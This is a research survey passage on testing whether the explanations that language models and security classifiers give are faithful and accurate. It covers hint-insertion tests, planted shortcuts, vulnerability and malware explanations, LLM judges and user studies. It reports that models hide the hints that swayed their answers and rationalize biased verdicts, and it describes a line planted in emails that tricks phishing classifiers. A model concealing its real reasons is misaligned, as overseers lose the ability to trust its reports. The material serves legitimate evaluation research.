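In an inserted-hint test, the researcher adds a cue that should not affect the answer and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the cue. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. In one version, the user asks whether the sentence "LeBron James took a corner kick" is plausible and adds a guess at the answer. In another, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt is option A. Models often switched to the suggested option and wrote reasoning that justified it without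 mentioning the suggestion.

Sometimes the effect of a hint is visible inside a calculation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a trigonometry problem given to a model with a hint that the answer is 4. An analysis of the model's internals showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

These early tests used models that reasoned only when prompted to. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason mention such cues significantly more often, though they still leave many out. Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

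Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, with 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Each model first answered every question without a hint. It then answered again with a hint pointing to a particular wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favored it. Young counted an answer as influenced if it differed from the first one and matched the hint. The measure is

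faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs that included one. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an LLM judge, found the hint acknowledged in the traces of 69.7% of those 10,276 runs. Across models, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had almost no relation to model size. Across hint types, it ranged from 35.5%, when the hint was that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation, to 79.4%, when the hint supposedly came from unauthorized access to the answer key.

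The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double the 2025 figure, but this doesn't show that the model improved. Young's hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments.

Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for words related to the hint. About 87.5% of the traces contained such words, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young suggests that models recognize the hint and systematically suppress it in their answers. Another possible explanation is that the prompt asked the models to select exactly one option, and a short answer has little room for reasons. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgments.

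A trace can mention a biasing cue and still be unfaithful. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) separates traces that rely on the cue, traces that mention it but dismiss it, and traces that never mention it. If the cue changed the answer, only the traces that rely on it are faithful. Some of the others reason correctly towards the true answer and then give the biased one. Readers can spot that contradiction, but they get no warning when a trace smoothly justifies the wrong answer.

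Parcalabescu and Frank raise a different objection, that we shouldn't expect a model's explanation to mention a cue the model doesn't recognize. A phishing classifier might have learned to react to a footer without representing it as a reason. That would make the omission understandable, but it wouldn't make the explanation faithful. A developer looking for shortcuts in the classifier needs to know about the footer even if the model can't report it.

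Chance can also distort the results. A model may switch to the hinted option for unrelated reasons, and its trace will then seem unfaithful for omitting a hint that had no effect. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of self-explanations should account for this randomness and not treat a single run as definitive.

No one appears to have published an inserted-hint test of a threat classifier. Islam and colleagues note that reasoning guardrails generally come without any analysis of whether their traces are faithful. The closest experiment is probably *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which tested language models that grade summaries. The researchers changed labels attached to the material and found that the models often rationalized their grades to fit. They tested only summaries and didn't report confidence intervals.

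A version for phishing would be easy to run. A researcher could take 200 emails that a classifier flags and add a line saying that another filter has already cleared the message. Suppose 50 verdicts change to "legitimate" and 20 of the new traces mention the line, for a faithfulness rate of 40%. With only two possible labels, some verdicts will flip by chance, so the researcher should also try a neutral line of the same length. If the neutral line flips ten verdicts, about ten of the 50 changes probably had nothing to do with the claim that the message was cleared, and the true rate is closer to 20 out of 40, or 50%. The test would also be realistic, since attackers can write such lines too.

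Results from general models may not apply to threat classifiers. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A shortcut such as the footer usually helps a classifier on its training data, so it may be more like the helpful hints, but no one has tested this.

### Planting a shortcut

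In a planted-shortcut test, the researcher trains a classifier to rely on a known irrelevant feature, rather than adding a hint to a finished model's input, and then checks which explanations reveal that feature. This test comes closest to supplying the missing record of a classifier's true reasons, because the researcher already knows one feature it relies on.

The footer could serve as the planted feature. The researcher takes phishing and harmless emails from the same source, so that no other shortcut separates them, and adds the footer to 95% of the phishing emails and 5% of the harmless ones. After training the classifier, the researcher checks that it uses the footer by adding the footer to new harmless emails and keeping those whose verdict changes from "legitimate" to "phishing". Only the footer differs between the two versions of each email, so it must have caused the change. An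 attribution method should then rank the footer near the top, and a self-explanation should mention it.

A second classifier is needed as a control. It is trained on the same emails, but with the footer added at random, so the footer does not help it predict the label. A method that also ranks the footer near the top for this classifier is responding to unusual text rather than to the model's behavior. A self-explanation that cites the link for both classifiers fails in the opposite way, because it does not change when the cause of the verdict does.

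This experiment would be especially useful for guardrails that learn to write explanations from a teacher model, because it would show how often they repeat the teacher's kind of reasons when the footer caused the verdict. Islam and Surdeanu's study and ARBITER both used existing datasets, so there was no planted cause to look for.

The main objection is that a planted shortcut is easier to find than a natural one. A method that finds the footer could still miss a more diffuse signal, such as the age of an email archive. Researchers can partly address this by also planting weaker shortcuts, such as a slight difference in punctuation or a pair of words that matters only when both are present. They should also show the explanations to people who don't know what was planted. Someone looking for the footer will recognize it from the words "free" and "mail" in a list of attributions, but a developer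 who doesn't know about it might not.

Researchers can also plant errors to test LLM judges that grade reasoning. *C2-Faith* (2026) starts with solutions to mathematical problems in which people have approved every step. A language model rewrites one middle step so that it looks plausible but no longer follows from the step before it, and the judge has to detect the fault. Even a judge that detects every such fault may be unable to tell whether a well-argued trace influenced a guardrail's verdict.

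### Whether the tests agree

These tests can give very different results for the same model, which suggests that they don't all measure faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight kinds of test on 11 language models and five tasks, with 100 examples of each task. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-2-7B's explanations passed the inserted-hint test 1% of the time. They passed 65% of the time in a test that inserts words into the input and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions them. In tests that altered the reasoning trace, they passed between 47% and 58% of the time.

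The results for GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, show how a test's rules can decide its outcome. On the same task, it scored 100% when the researchers inserted hints or paraphrased its reasoning, and 0% when they cut the reasoning short, replaced it with dots or added mistakes. GPT-2's answers didn't respond to any of these changes, which the first two tests count as a pass and the other three count as a failure. The scores therefore don't show how GPT-2 reached its answers.

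Repeating a test can also change its result. Parcalabescu and Frank ran the tests three times on part of their data, and the results of most tests varied widely because the models wrote different explanations each time. CC-SHAP's results were much more stable, but that doesn't show that it measures faithfulness.

Even a single inserted-hint test gives different results depending on who grades it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, graded the same 10,276 traces in three ways. A search for telltale phrases found that 74.4% acknowledged the hint. Passing the remaining traces to a panel of three language models raised the figure to 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4, which judged all the traces by itself, gave 69.7%. The differences between the panel method and Claude depended strongly on the kind of hint:

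| Hint | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor favors this option | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose this option before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata contains the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor hint, 883 traces passed only the panel method and two passed only Claude's. The phrase search accepts any trace that mentions the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer. Claude's stricter standard is closer to faithfulness because all these answers had changed to match the hint. A trace that mentions the professor's opinion and then claims to reach the same answer independently is therefore misleading. Claude may also have misjudged some traces, and Young doesn't treat any of the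 three methods as correct.

The choice of grader changes which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with the panel method and seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young recommends that researchers report results from several graders instead of a single number.

Disagreements like these may explain some contradictions in research on general models. Wang, Yu and colleagues cite studies that found the most faithful reasoning in models of about 13 billion parameters and others that found larger models more faithful. Researchers also disagree about whether unfaithful traces tend to be longer. The studies used different models and tests, so it is hard to know which findings reflect the models rather than the tests.

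Published figures for threat classifiers are also hard to compare. ARBITER's average AOPC of 0.531 measures the drop in confidence on correctly flagged prompts, LEG's result is a drop in F1 on a whole test set, and Llama-2-7B's 0.97 on phishing emails is the similarity between two lists of attributions. An operator choosing between these models would have to run the same test on all of them, with random deletions or neutral hints as a control.

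## Checking whether an explanation is accurate

A faithful explanation can still be wrong about the threat. If a classifier flags a function because it misread a line of code, an explanation that repeats the misreading describes the classifier correctly but misleads the developer. Accuracy is easier to check than faithfulness in one respect, because the check requires no access to the classifier. However, the explanation must be compared with a trustworthy account of the threat, which someone has to write by hand for most threats.

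### What a fix reveals

Vulnerable code is the best material for testing explanations because developers usually leave a record of what was wrong. When they repair a flaw, the change shows which lines were at fault, and the discussion around it often explains why. Many flaws also have an entry in CVE, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The repaired function serves as a control because it is almost identical to the vulnerable one but lacks the flaw, so a classifier that had identified the flaw would label the two differently.

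*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a C function that writes out a connection's details as text. For one type of connection, the function calls strncpy, which copies a string up to a set length, and this call can read beyond the memory it was meant to read. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labelled the function vulnerable, but its explanation attributed the vulnerability to a later call to sprintf, which writes text without checking that it fits. The explanation also described the faulty use of strncpy as "good practice". A developer who trusted it would probably rewrite the sprintf call and leave the real flaw in place.

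The explanation is plausible because sprintf has caused many overflows in other programs, and the call might be unsafe here too. A fix documents only one flaw in the function, so an explanation that names a different flaw can be true and still count as wrong. The praise for strncpy is a mistake whether or not the sprintf call is safe.

Some flaws cannot be seen in the function itself. Sun and Meng (2026), in *DREA*, describe a Python method that looks protected because it checks the user's permission before publishing a draft. The method checks only whether the user may publish in general, which anyone may by default, not whether they may publish that particular draft. An accurate explanation has to identify what the check omits. Sun and Meng found that when models reasoned wrongly, they often cited "insufficient input validation", whatever the actual flaw was.

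### How often a correct verdict has the wrong reason

Lu and colleagues tested ten models, from small ones such as Llama 3.2 3B to Grok-4, on 114 documented flaws. Each model saw the vulnerable and the repaired code under two prompts, one of which named the type of flaw to look for, for a total of 4,560 answers. GPT-5, acting as an LLM judge, compared the root cause in each answer with a reference. In 725 of the 2,394 answers with a correct verdict (30.3%), the cause did not match the reference. The rate was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the type of flaw.

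The verdicts were barely better than guesses. Half of the code samples were vulnerable, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, and 2,394 of the 4,560 verdicts (52.5%) were correct. Many of the correct verdicts must have been lucky guesses, which are unlikely to come with the right reason.

The 30.3% may also understate the problem for real flaws, because the 2,394 correct verdicts include some on repaired code, which had no flaw left to explain. With the basic prompt, the models gave 1,172 correct verdicts but only 1,140 answers about vulnerable code, so at least 32 of those verdicts were about repaired code. If half of all the correct verdicts were about vulnerable code and all the mismatches were too, the error rate for those explanations would be 61%. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable samples but found the right cause in fewer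 than 10%, so it gave the wrong reason for more than seven in eight of its correct alarms.

Sun and Meng counted only correct alarms, so their figures bear on this question more directly. They used 100 Python flaws and their fixes. Each model worked either from the function alone or with DREA, a system in which the model plans an investigation and a smaller model searches the rest of the project. An LLM judge then compared the model's reasons with the CVE entry and the fix. Sun and Meng call a correct alarm with the wrong reason a "lucky hit".

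| Model | Code available | Flaws caught (of 100) | Caught for the right reason | Lucky hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Function only | 42 | 31 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | Whole project | 53 | 36 | 32% |
| GLM-4.7 | Function only | 54 | 29 | 46% |
| GLM-4.7 | Whole project | 59 | 32 | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Function only | 39 | 23 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Whole project | 80 | 36 | 55% |

When given the whole project, DeepSeek detected 41 more flaws but correctly explained only 13 more. It also flagged 45 of the 100 repaired functions, so its higher detection rate partly reflects a greater tendency to flag code as flawed.

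A still higher figure comes from Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, who present an auditing system called VERA. Before building it, they had two security experts read what four models wrote about 64 use-after-free flaws, in which a program uses memory it has already released, and about the repaired versions. The paper reports three percentages from this reading, and each has a different denominator:

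| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| About 60% | Verdicts with fabricated or unverifiable claims | Correct verdicts |
| 55–61% | Factually wrong claims | Claims that cite outside knowledge, such as a CVE entry |
| 19–34% | Responses with unverifiable assumptions about unseen code or project conventions | All responses |

The figure in the second row comes mainly from Claude Sonnet 5, which cited outside knowledge in 44% of its responses, compared with at most 2% for each of the other three models. For each of those three, the flaws in the second and third rows can together affect at most 28% of responses. This is hard to reconcile with a rate of 60% among all correct verdicts unless the headline figure also includes other mistakes, such as naming the wrong type of vulnerability. Including those would make a large difference, because the models named the right type for only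 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions. The 60% therefore does not measure the same quantity that Lu and colleagues or Sun and Meng reported.

Even a correct reason can depend on superficial features of the code. Lu and colleagues altered 100 small test programs without removing their flaws, for example by renaming variables and adding code that never runs. They scored the models with a version of F1 that counts a correct alarm with the wrong reason as a miss. With the basic prompt, the average score fell from about 53 to 27. When the prompt named the type of flaw, it fell less, from 62 to 48. A model that had traced the flaw through the program should have given the same explanation before and after the changes.

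### A study with far better results

Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*. They graded 986 explanations by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini. An explanation scored 2 for correctness if it gave the right type of flaw, location and root cause, 1 if partly right, and 0 if fundamentally wrong. Of the 986, 928 scored 2 and 37 scored 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 got full marks for correctness and completeness in 93.6% of cases.

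Better models can't explain much of the gap, since GPT-5.2 and the other models that Sun and Meng tested are about as recent. The more generous scale doesn't explain much of it either, because the error rate is only 6% even if every score of 1 counts as wrong.

The data may explain some of the difference. Lira and colleagues used only vulnerable functions, so a model that flagged everything would have been right every time, and the study couldn't show whether a model would have written the same explanation for the repaired version. On Python code, the four models flagged between 73% and 95% of the flaws when given only the function. Sun and Meng's models caught between 39% and 54%. Lira and colleagues' examples may have been easier, or the models may have memorized them during training, as the researchers acknowledge. But Lu and colleagues drew partly on the same collection of flaws, ReposVul,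 and still found many wrong reasons.

It is also unclear which verdicts were graded. Lira and colleagues sampled 251 functions from a pool of 401 and describe the graded texts as explanations of detected vulnerabilities. But GPT-4.1 Mini flagged only 341 functions in the entire dataset, so it must have missed at least 60 of the 401, and a random sample of 251 should include nearly 40 of those. An explanation of why a function is safe can't identify its flaw, yet only 17 of GPT-4.1 Mini's 251 explanations scored 0. Either flagged functions were overrepresented in the sample, or the grader was lenient.

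One person graded the explanations against the CVE record. Someone who already knows the flaw may read a vague explanation as a description of it, and without a second grader there is no way to measure how often this happened. In the two less favorable studies, pairs of experts independently checked part of the grading, so those results deserve more weight. The disagreement will remain, though, until someone grades the same explanations by both procedures.

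### Malware and the analyst's report

No fix isolates the harmful part of a malicious program, so researchers have to rely on what analysts wrote about it. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?*, built a benchmark called MalEval from 230 malicious Android apps, 25 harmless ones and 62 expert reports. They converted the reports and the models' explanations into triplets of an action, an asset and a target. "Steal text messages and send them to the attacker's server" becomes (steal, SMS, attacker's server). A program then scores each pair of triplets:

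S = 0.6 × (same action) + 0.3 × (same asset) + 0.1 × (same target)

Each bracket is 1 if the parts match and 0 otherwise, and a total of at least 0.8 counts as a match. A model that gets only the target wrong scores 0.9 and passes, while one that reports stolen photos instead of text messages scores 0.7 and fails.

These are the results for four of the seven models, which date from 2024 and 2025:

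| Model | Malware still judged malicious | Harmless apps cleared | Cited code supports the claim | Evidence F1 against expert reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 41% | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 36% | 69% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 48% | 92% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90% | 88% | 87% | 30% |

Gemini usually cited code that supported its claims, according to LLM judges, but its evidence seldom matched the analysts'. In one of the study's examples, a model reported that a banking trojan encrypted data and downloaded a file, then called it a general trojan. The expert report said that the trojan fetched phishing material from the attacker's server and stole financial data. Such an explanation may contain no false statements and still omit the malware's purpose. A low evidence score can therefore reflect false claims, missing ones, or both.

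Some of the mismatch also comes from the reports used as the reference. The 62 reports cover 230 apps because analysts usually describe a whole family of malware, and an individual app may lack a behavior that the report mentions or have one that it omits. The models worked from summaries of the code, but some behaviors show only when an app runs. Packing also hid the main code of 41 of the apps. An F1 of 30% may therefore understate how often the models' claims are true.

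Another experiment shows more clearly that verdicts can improve without better explanations. Zheng and colleagues gave the models additional facts about each app, such as its name, version and signer. The share of harmless apps that Gemini cleared rose from 48% to 83%, but the evidence scores of the models as a group changed little or inconsistently.

*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed reference. People had labelled 370 malicious packages using a set of 47 indicators, such as running hidden code or sending data to an outside server. Thirteen models had to name the indicators in each package. Their average F1 was 0.69 for the broad category of behavior and 0.48 for the specific indicator. About 92% of responses included at least one correct indicator, but only 0.3% gave the exact list,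 which is difficult because packages often had eight or nine indicators. Still, 74% of responses named some correct indicators, missed others and invented some.

Some claims were especially unreliable. When a model reported that a package downloads another malicious program (a "payload dropper"), it was wrong 84% of the time. The models also missed 75% of the packages whose names imitated a popular package, but this is weaker evidence of how well they read code, because recognising an imitation requires knowing which packages are popular. The scoring also has a flaw, because a model got credit for naming the right indicator even if it pointed to the wrong line.

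The same models' verdicts on whole packages had average F1 scores between 0.40 and 0.99, though that test used only ten malicious files and 93 harmless ones. In a system like MARS, where a fixed rule turns a model's claims into a malware score, an invented indicator would make the score wrong even if the rule was applied correctly.

### Which words make a prompt harmful?

Harmful prompts don't come with a fix or an analyst's report to check an explanation against, so someone has to choose which words count as the reference. In *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), language models made most of those choices. The benchmark contains 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, along with reasoning traces and answers that four models wrote in response. DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi-K2.5 labelled every item as safe or unsafe and quoted the passage that justified the label. The majority decided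 the label. A quotation was kept if the model that chose it had voted with the majority and a program could find the exact words in the text. People intervened only when no quotation met both conditions.

Among 18 guardrails, YuFeng-XGuard-8B came closest to this evidence. Its labels on prompts had an F1 of 88.3%, but its quotations had a token F1, which measures word overlap, of only 11.7%. On reasoning traces, the figures were 84.3% and 14.9%. PolyGuard-8B labelled prompts better, with an F1 of 91.2%, but was worse at finding the evidence.

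LEG, the guardrail that marks the words behind its verdict, scored 79.6% on what sounds like the same task. The main difference is probably that LEG was tested on words marked by GPT-4o mini, the model it had learned from, while YuFeng-XGuard had to match the choices of three models whose annotations it had not been trained to imitate. LEG's annotations also tended to be single words or short phrases, such as "hack", but many of TRACE's prompts disguise a harmful request with one of ten attack strategies, which may spread the evidence over a longer passage.

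A quotation's length strongly affects its token F1 as researchers usually calculate it. Suppose the reference is a 20-word sentence and the guardrail quotes only the four words that name the weapon. All four are in the reference, so precision is 100%, but recall is 4/20, or 20%, and the F1 is 33%. A reader might well prefer the shorter quotation. For safe prompts, which make up 43% of TRACE, it is often unclear what a good quotation would be, because no particular words make an ordinary question harmless.

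The 11.7% therefore measures how far a guardrail's quotations agree with those of three other models, which measures accuracy only indirectly. The search for exact words shows that a quotation is genuine, but not that it is the reason the prompt is harmful. A human expert who marked words for LEG's prompts agreed only moderately with GPT-4o mini. A more informative benchmark would have several people mark each prompt independently and report how well they agree with each other, since a guardrail can't be expected to agree with them much better than that.

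Explanations of phishing verdicts fall between those for code and those for prompts in how easily they can be checked. Anyone can look up whether a link's domain was registered yesterday, but there is nowhere to look up whether an email's tone is manipulative. For emails, the cues that Winokur and colleagues marked could serve as a reference. Attributions from a different classifier would be a poor reference because they describe that classifier, not the danger of the link. If LIME shows that a classifier reacts to "login" in a web address, and a language model also cites "login", both systems may have learned the same shortcut.

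### Language models as graders

Reading thousands of explanations takes experts a long time, so most of these studies used LLM judges. Lu and colleagues used GPT-5 and had two annotators check 400 of its judgments, half matches and half mismatches. The annotators worked independently on 360 of them. GPT-5 was wrong on 1.5% of the matches and 9% of the mismatches, for an average accuracy of 94.75%.

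Because the two error rates differ, the judge was slightly too strict. If the same rates hold for correct verdicts, about 660 of the 725 mismatches were real and about 25 of the 1,669 matches were wrong. This would lower the share of wrong reasons from 30.3% to 28.6%.

GPT-5 had also drafted the reference causes, so it could have favored explanations that resembled its own. The researchers limited this risk by testing only on flaws that people had checked. For 100 of these flaws, two researchers worked out the cause without seeing GPT-5's version, and their conclusions matched it every time. For the other 14, GPT-5 was left with conflicting evidence, and people resolved the conflict.

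Sun and Meng used GPT-4.1 as the judge. In 50 cases, it agreed with one expert 96% of the time and with the other 94%, while the experts agreed with each other 92% of the time. The sample is small enough that one disagreement changes a rate by two percentage points, but both studies suggest that a language model can reliably check whether an explanation matches a given reference.

Judging an explanation without a reference is harder because the judge has to analyze the code itself. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a C function that deletes an entry from a cache. According to a comment, one call removes the entry, but it only takes the entry out of an index. A model relied on the comment and reported a use-after-free at the next line. The function does contain a use-after-free, but it occurs further down, where the function frees the memory and then writes the entry's name to a log.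 The comment also misled the LLM judge, which accepted the explanation.

Hu and colleagues report that judges given free-form explanations missed 87% of the reasoning errors that VERA found. The researchers counted everything VERA flagged as a real error, though no person checked how many of the flags were correct. In addition, VERA examined structured records that the models had written separately from the free-form explanations, so some of the errors the judges "missed" may never have been in the text they read.

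The judges' results also depended heavily on their instructions. VERA flagged 26% of records for skipped steps in the reasoning. Judges asked for an overall assessment flagged 10% or 11% of the free-form explanations, and judges told to look for eight kinds of error flagged between 76% and 97%. A judge whose results vary this much with its prompt can't provide a reliable error rate on its own.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers planted known errors in structured records and gave the same records to VERA and LLM judges. When they put changes in memory in the wrong order or added a false one, VERA caught every error. GPT-4.1 caught 0% to 50%, depending on the type of vulnerability, and DeepSeek-V3 caught 62% to 91%. Mistral Large caught all of them with almost no false alarms, but on other kinds of error it raised false alarms in up to 26% of cases.

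### Claims a program can check

VERA can use ordinary code for most of its checks because it doesn't start from prose. It asks the model to fill in a record with four parts: the variables and memory operations that matter, the changes in memory step by step, the types of flaw found, and the verdict. Each piece of memory is in one of three states, namely unassigned, allocated or freed. A use-after-free is then simply an access to memory in the freed state. For the cache function, a correct record would include these steps:

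| Operation | State of the entry afterwards |
|---|---|
| Look up the entry | Allocated |
| Take it out of the index | Allocated |
| Release its memory | Freed |
| Write its name to the log | Freed, so this access is the flaw |

The mistaken model would enter "freed" in the second row. A program can search the code for an operation that frees memory at that point, find none and reject the claim. It can also report that the record omits the real release in the third row. In prose, the same mistake would take up half a sentence, and a reader might skim past it.

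The method works less well when a claim depends on meaning. VERA still uses a language model to detect unsupported assumptions, and with GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3 it caught only 20% to 55% of those the researchers planted. With Mistral, it caught at least 90% but raised more false alarms in some tests. A program also can't confirm what a function does if the excerpt doesn't include the function's code.

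Strict checks may flag explanations that are good enough. VERA requires the record to list every relevant variable and operation, so a model that correctly explains a flaw but leaves out an unrelated pointer can fail. This complicates one of the paper's main findings, that errors are as common when the verdict is correct as when it is incorrect. For changes in memory, the error rate was 39% in both cases. Hu and colleagues conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons, but many of the flagged errors may be slips in filling out the form that had no bearing on the verdict. Only people reading a sample of the flagged records could distinguish these slips from faulty reasoning.

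Two results offer some support for the researchers' view that the models react to code that looks dangerous and then write an account to match. In 32% of 777 pairs, VERA found the same kinds of error in the records for the vulnerable and the repaired function, although mistakes in filling in the form could also recur when two functions are nearly identical. All six models also flagged 103 safe functions, more than the 37 real flaws they all missed.

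The simplest check is whether the things an explanation mentions exist, but it catches relatively few errors because an explanation can cite only real lines of code and still be wrong about what they do. In MalEval, between 69% and 93% of a model's references to functions were genuine, yet no model's evidence F1 reached 30%. Lu and colleagues found that models invented variables or function calls less often than they misread code or ignored a safeguard that was plainly there.

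A model can also be trained to structure its reasoning. Lu and colleagues trained DAGVUL, an 8-billion-parameter model, to write numbered steps that each name the earlier steps they depend on. The training rewards chains in which every step leads to a conclusion and the conclusion is correct. When the prompt named the type of flaw, DAGVUL scored 78.9% on the measure that requires the right reason, compared with 76.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the reward doesn't depend on whether each step is true, so a chain that begins with a misread line can still earn it if the verdict is right.

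## Whether explanations help analysts and users

A faithful and accurate explanation may still not help its reader. Studies with people measure four outcomes: whether readers like the explanation, trust the classifier more, decide faster, and make better decisions. A good result on one outcome is weak evidence about the others.

Better decisions depend on accepting right verdicts and rejecting wrong ones. If c is the share of verdicts that are right, A the share of right verdicts the reader accepts, and R the share of wrong verdicts the reader rejects, then

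share of correct decisions = c × A + (1 − c) × R

Suppose 80% of a classifier's verdicts are right. Analysts who see only the label accept 80% of the right verdicts and reject 50% of the wrong ones, so 74% of their decisions are correct. With a persuasive explanation, they accept 95% of the right verdicts but reject only 20% of the wrong ones. The share of correct decisions rises to 80%, although the analysts catch far fewer of the classifier's errors. If only 60% of the verdicts were right, the same explanation would lower the share of correct decisions from 68% to 65%. A study therefore has to include wrong verdicts and report both how often analysts accept right verdicts and how often they reject wrong ones.

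### What readers prefer

In *Can LLMs Explain AI?* (2026), Freitas, Rodrigues and colleagues asked 38 people to compare three explanations of a classifier that sorts network traffic into normal traffic, port scans and bot attacks. One was a set of SHAP and LIME plots. The other two were texts based on the same results, one written by GPT-5 and one by the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. Six participants had advanced knowledge of cybersecurity, and the rest had basic or intermediate knowledge.

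When asked which explanation was most useful, 22 people chose GPT-5's text, 13 chose GPT-OSS-20B's and three chose the plots alone. Twenty-five people found GPT-5's text easy to understand, compared with 14 for the plots. But 21 people thought the plots were suitable for technical readers, slightly more than the 19 who thought GPT-5's text was.

These preferences can't show that prose leads to better decisions, because the participants made no decisions. The classifier was also 99.8% accurate on this dataset, so there were hardly any wrong verdicts to reject. Both texts drew on real attributions, whereas the models overrated a feature that barely affected the classifier when they explained it without SHAP or LIME. The comparison excluded those faulty texts, so we don't know whether readers would have liked them just as much.

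### Security analysts and alerts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a trial that Microsoft ran on its own product with 167 professional analysts. Each analyst sorted 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Of the analysts, 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the AI agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had classified as malicious at the front of the queue. The remaining 59 got the emails in the same order but didn't know that an AI had chosen it.

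The agent made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted some, attaching reasons that suited the email but supported the wrong verdict. The table shows how often analysts gave the same answer as the agent:

| Agent's verdict | Analysts without AI | Analysts who saw verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 82% | 88% |
| Malicious, wrong | 48% | 54% |
| Not malicious, correct | 65% | 86% |
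| Not malicious, wrong | 17% | 46% |

The differences for "malicious" verdicts were not statistically significant. For "not malicious" verdicts, the analysts accepted more correct verdicts but also let through far more real phishing.

The reasons may not have caused this. Bono had told the analysts that 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which gave them good grounds to agree. The verdict appeared on the main screen, while the reason was in a separate file that some analysts may never have opened. No group saw verdicts without reasons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the verdicts.

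In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people to check 20 alerts from a drone network. The participants had experience of AI, but not necessarily of security. The detector was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. One group saw only the detector's verdicts, without explanations. A second had a dashboard with SHAP values, counterfactuals and other explanations, and a third could ask a language model about the same evidence.

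| Average result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Decided correctly | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Gave up a wrong answer for a right verdict | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer despite a wrong verdict | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both interfaces improved accuracy, but someone who agreed with every verdict would have scored 70%. If each decision was a yes or no to the verdict, the averages imply that A rose from 76% to 93% with either interface. R was 30% with either the bare verdict or the dashboard, but 20% with the chat. The last row of the table looks worse for the dashboard because it counts only people who started with the right answer. It is also the noisiest row, since each person saw only six wrong verdicts. The chat group rated their explanations slightly more useful than the dashboard group did, but their decisions were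 no better.

Showing users fewer features may help them more than improving the explanations. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that selects the features relevant to a network alert. It shows SHAP evidence for and against each type of attack but doesn't recommend an answer. The 13 participants, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detector, classified four alerts with all the features and four with the selection. With the selection, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5% (from 34 to 45 correct answers out of 52), and the time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. Average trust in the explanations did not rise (5.23 to 4.95). When participants could open all the features again, accuracy fell back to 65.4%, though fatigue may have contributed because that condition always came last.

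In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) compared four styles of explanation with 12 analysts and 12 students, who each judged four alerts in each style. Participants were right 65% of the time with a confidence bar, 71% with two or three sentences of prose, 78% with counterfactuals and 82% with a confidence bar expandable into prose. They were fastest with prose, at 16.7 seconds per alert, and slowest with counterfactuals, at 21.2 seconds. No style showed a verdict alone, so the study doesn't show how much any of them improved on one. Rajhans also doesn't report how often people rejected wrong recommendations.

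### End users and moderators

Studies of phishing warnings with explanations are smaller or measure opinions. In *APOLLO* (2024), people rated warnings written by a language model as slightly more understandable than those in Chrome, Firefox and Edge. These ratings don't measure whether people would have avoided the link. *PiMRef* (2025) asked ten people to judge plain emails and ten others to judge the same emails with the claimed sender and the requested action highlighted. The second group rated the explanations 4.7 out of 5 for helpfulness. With groups this small, only a very large difference in accuracy could be distinguished from chance.

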